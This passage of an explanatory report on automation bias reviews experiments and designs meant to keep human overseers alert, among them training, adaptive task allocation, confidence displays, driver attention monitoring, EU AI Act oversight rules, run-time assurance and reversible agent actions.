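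Workload is another concern because many cars can need help at once. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request for help an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them takes 25 hours of work every hour, which 70 people can easily handle. If every car sends six requests an hour, the work rises to 150 hours and cars have to wait. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. The company said the surge in requests caused delays, and stopped cars blocked some junctions.

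Waymo's crash record includes any effect its remote staff have on safety, but it does not show how large that effect is or how often they catch a mistake. To measure that, a company would have to publish how many requests for help its cars send, how long staff take to answer and how many answers are wrong. It would also have to review drives in which the car did not request help, to find out how often it should have.

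## Training, design and rules meant to prevent overreliance

People who fail to check a machine have usually been told to. The officers of the Royal Majesty had orders to plot the ship's position every hour, and Uber's test operator in Tempe was in the car mainly to watch the road. Other remedies change what people know, what work they do, what they see, or what happens if they stop paying attention. Some of these have worked better than instructions alone.

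### Training and accountability

The experiment in Skitka's report to NASA that compared students working alone with pairs also tested three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

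| Training | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Students must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Students must check the aid, and learned about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the third group, which learned about the errors, did significantly better than the others, making about a third fewer commission errors. The order to check and the on-screen reminder had no measurable effect. None of the training reduced omission errors. A wrong instruction gives a person something to check at a particular moment, but when the aid misses an event, she has to notice it without any prompt. The students took the test straight after their training, so the benefit may fade.

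Adding a second student made no difference to automation bias either. Mosier and colleagues' 2001 companion study found that two-pilot professional airline crews made these errors too. This shows that a second pilot does not eliminate automation bias, but the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show whether a second pilot reduces it.

Holding people accountable for their work has had mixed results. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors, but those accountable for their speed did not. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they held airline pilots accountable, which may be because pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives.

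Accountability can also increase overreliance if an employer measures what is easy to count. A hospital can easily count how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour, but it may not learn for years which cancers she missed. If it judges her mainly on speed, she has a reason to accept the software's advice without checking it.

Training can also include real failures of the machine. In the space-capsule experiments, this made people check more, but the benefit may extend only to the kind of failure they have seen.

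### Returning the task to the person

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried to improve people's monitoring of automation by briefly giving the automated task back to them. Participants did the same three tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiment, over three 30-minute sessions. In the first 40 minutes, every group detected few of the failures in the automated engine monitoring. One group then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been detecting too few failures switched to manual monitoring for those ten minutes. The control groups kept the automation throughout.

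After the automation resumed, both groups that had taken a turn doing the task manually detected significantly more of its failures. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how often people would need a manual turn over a working day. It also doesn't show whether the manual work reminded participants what a fault looked like or simply interrupted a habit of not looking.

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) calls automation adaptive if the system shifts tasks between itself and the person, and adaptable if the person does. Adaptable automation leaves the person in charge, but it gives a busy pilot one more thing to do.

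An adaptive system needs a trigger, a rule for when to switch. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, describe four basic kinds, which could work like this in the tank example:

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | The controller takes over the valve when a fire alarm sounds | Ignores how well the operator is coping |
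| The operator's performance | The controller takes over when she lets the level drift | Needs a great deal of data on normal performance |
| A model of the operator | The controller returns the valve after two hours because a model predicts that her attention has lapsed | She may not behave as the model predicts |
| Physical signals | The controller returns the valve when her brain activity suggests that she is not engaged | The signals may have another cause |

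Bailey and colleagues had 40 students do a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. For half of them, a measure based on their brain waves controlled the switches. Each of the others received the same switches as one of these students, regardless of their own brain activity. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but among students with a high potential for complacency, those whose own brain activity controlled the switches had better situation awareness. Since every student's task switched back and forth, the experiment could not show whether switching itself was useful.

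In a second experiment, students who turned on the automation by pressing a button reported a higher workload and did worse on another task than students who received the same changes in automation without having to choose them.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and reported that adaptive automation improved the handling of failures and related safety measures by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Systems that adapted to the operator's state worked best, and those that adapted to performance worked worst. These figures need caution because the confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload are all exactly 0.5 wide, which is unlikely to happen by chance, and because the comparison groups included both fixed automation and manual work. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the NRC, also found benefits but said that research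 on recognising and recovering from failures was limited.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* points out that each switch burdens people, whether they are taking control, giving it up or resuming it. An automatic switch can also cause mode confusion, because the operator did not request the change of mode. A performance trigger may also respond to a deliberate action as if it were an error, for example by taking the valve from the operator while she is lowering the level on purpose.

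Returning a task to a person also exposes the system to human error. Suppose the tank operator lets the level become dangerous once in 1,000 hours when working by hand. The controller fails once in 10,000 hours and she catches half of its failures, so an uncaught failure occurs once in 20,000 hours. If she takes the valve for ten minutes in every eight-hour shift, her own mistakes will make the level dangerous about once in 48,000 hours. Working by hand makes the plant safer only if it raises the share of controller failures she catches from half to more than about 70%. Airlines face a similar trade-off when they encourage pilots to fly by hand, although a simulator lets people practise without this risk.

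### Showing people what the machine knows

A pilot who knows only an aid's overall reliability cannot tell whether to believe it at a given moment. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that showed an aid's level of confidence in each of its judgements about ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence level change during the flight.

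Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. This is strong evidence for a simulator study, because the participants were experts and the researchers measured stalls as well as opinions.

Displaying a machine's confidence helps only if that confidence falls when the machine is likely to be wrong. A tank controller with a stuck sensor could still show complete confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to produce for language models than for earlier predictive systems. Expressions of doubt can still help. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not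 sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately.

Designers can also show people the information the machine is using. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes experiments with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid suggested how to keep aircraft apart. After a long run of good advice, it made a suggestion that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had an extra side-view display of the aircraft's heights.

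Participants without the display did much worse when the aid first failed. The display greatly reduced this drop in performance, and slightly improved performance when the aid was right. Wickens suggests that this kind of transparency may be a "free lunch", because it protects against failures without giving up the benefits of automation. The display let people see the second conflict for themselves, much as a flow meter lets the tank operator discover a stuck level sensor. It did not explain the aid's reasoning.

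Explanations of an AI system's reasoning have a weaker record:

- In 2022 Schemmer and colleagues pooled experiments on AI advice and found that adding explanations did not improve people's decisions compared with showing the AI's prediction alone.
- In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone, and neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed this.
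- In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

In Jabbour and colleagues' study of hospital clinicians, some participants saw images highlighting the parts of an X-ray that had influenced the AI. The images could have revealed that a model was biased, because the biased models often relied on features unrelated to the disease. But the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with the images and 11.3 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

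An explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. In a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They relied on its wrong answers less when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot. A highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't make checking as easy, because the clinician still has to work out what the patch shows and whether it matters.

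### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some systems hold back their advice until the user has made a decision. In an online experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), 199 people chose ingredients to replace in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. As a group, people using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who were immediately shown the suggestion and an explanation.

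People in Skitka's experiment could ignore the "Verify" prompt without penalty, but these designs changed what people had to do before they could use the advice. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more, so the designs may be least effective for the people who need them most.

Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They may have become attached to their first answers.

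The method also takes time. If a radiologist normally spends 60 seconds on a scan and deciding first adds 15, she reads 48 scans an hour instead of 60. A hospital could require it for one scan in ten, chosen at random, which would add an average of 1.5 seconds per scan. This would do little to protect the other nine patients, but the hospital would find out whether its radiologists were losing the ability to work without the software.

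### Monitoring drivers' attention

Partly automated cars check whether the driver is supervising them. Some detect small movements of the steering wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's head or eyes. A steering sensor can detect a hand on the wheel but not whether the driver is reading a message. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, assessed the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems and rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

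Drivers respond to attention alerts but also learn how to satisfy them. In another IIHS study that year, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds, and fewer warnings escalated after the first week. But as they learned how the system worked, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the warnings. The car monitored attention through steering movements, so a camera might have produced a different result.

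Drivers can watch the road and still fail to act. In 2018 Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise highly reliable automation on a test track for about 30 minutes. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, which the automation did not avoid. Twenty-one drivers hit the object while looking at it. They had received instructions about the system's limits but apparently still expected it to steer or brake.

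This is a serious limitation of attention monitoring, though 55 drivers avoided the object. A camera can reduce the danger from a driver looking at a phone, but a driver who sees the obstacle and thinks the car will stop needs to understand better what the system can do, or needs a car that brakes on its own.

In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues studied a reversal of the usual roles, in which the person drives and the automation takes over if an eye-tracking system detects distraction. The driver works continuously while the machine monitors. The driver may still come to rely on the backup if she notices how well it works, so designers might choose not to announce when it is active.

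### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and some medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, detect problems, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. These overseers must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the law calls "automation bias".

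The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments the EU agreed that year delayed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices.

The experiments support only part of this approach. Teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced their commission errors, and Article 14 specifically mentions systems that give recommendations. But the training did not reduce omission errors. People need to be able to overrule or stop a system, but they won't do so in response to a failure they haven't noticed.

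For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If neither knows the other's answer, they have less opportunity to leave the checking to each other, as Skitka's pairs, who shared a screen, may have done. They may still make the same mistake if the photograph is misleading.

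*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, divides the influences on automation bias into those from users, technical design and organisations. The AI Act covers all three to some extent. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But neither Article 26 nor Article 14, which covers human oversight, sets the share of errors an overseer must catch, so a company could meet many of the requirements on paper without showing that its oversight works.

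### Whether required oversight shifts the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that the person nearest an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's analogy, the person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

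In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally cannot do what such policies ask of them, and that the policies could therefore do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review the decision.

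One reply is that people do catch errors, and more in some settings than in others. In the second space-capsule experiment, 77 of 88 students rejected the wrong diagnosis. Human reviewers can also do work that isn't judged by accuracy alone, such as hearing an appeal from someone refused a loan, who might otherwise have nobody to ask.

Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that effective oversight requires the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The Lion Air crew lacked information because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals. The operator in Tempe, by contrast, could see the road and use the brake. She was responsible for not watching, but Uber was also responsible for making one person watch for hours with rarely anything to do.

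These replies limit the objection but do not provide the evidence Green demands. An organisation can gather some by planting errors and counting how many its staff catch. Airports test screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted errors also make errors more frequent, which may keep people checking. But they take up staff time, and people may learn to recognise the fakes.

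### Making a system safe without a prompt rescue

Where a person is unlikely to intervene in time, designers can make the system safe without relying on her. A drone standard from the international standards body ASTM (2021) covers run-time assurance, a way of using software that engineers cannot fully verify. The complex software, such as a machine-learning autopilot, normally controls the aircraft. A simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits. If so, the monitor passes control to a simpler backup, which might make the aircraft climb away from the ground.

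The standard's examples include a ground-collision avoidance system, like the one some American F-16 fighters have had since 2014. The F-16 system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, just before a crash would become unavoidable, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved several pilots who were unconscious or disoriented. Its designers made it wait until an alert pilot would normally have acted, which keeps false alarms rare and gives pilots little reason to switch it off.

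An independent shutdown system can keep a plant's safety from depending on the operator's alertness. Suppose a tank controller fails once in 10,000 hours and the shutdown system fails to respond one time in 1,000. A dangerous failure gets past both about once in 10 million hours, even if the operator is asleep. If she is awake and catches half of the controller's failures before the shutdown system has to act, the interval doubles to about 20 million hours.

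The calculation holds only if the backup is independent and correct. MCAS was also meant to keep an aircraft within safe limits, but it relied on a single sensor. A backup also needs a safe action to take. It can close a tank's inlet or, in many cases, stop a car, but it has to keep an airliner over the Atlantic flying.

For many AI agents, the simplest equivalent is to make harmful actions reversible. The hospital might allow the agent that moves patient records to mark old backups for deletion but not to erase them for 30 days. If the user approves the plan without noticing that step, she has a month to discover the mistake. The delay would not help if the agent sent private records to the wrong person, so the hospital would also have to prevent it from sending records outside the hospital's network.
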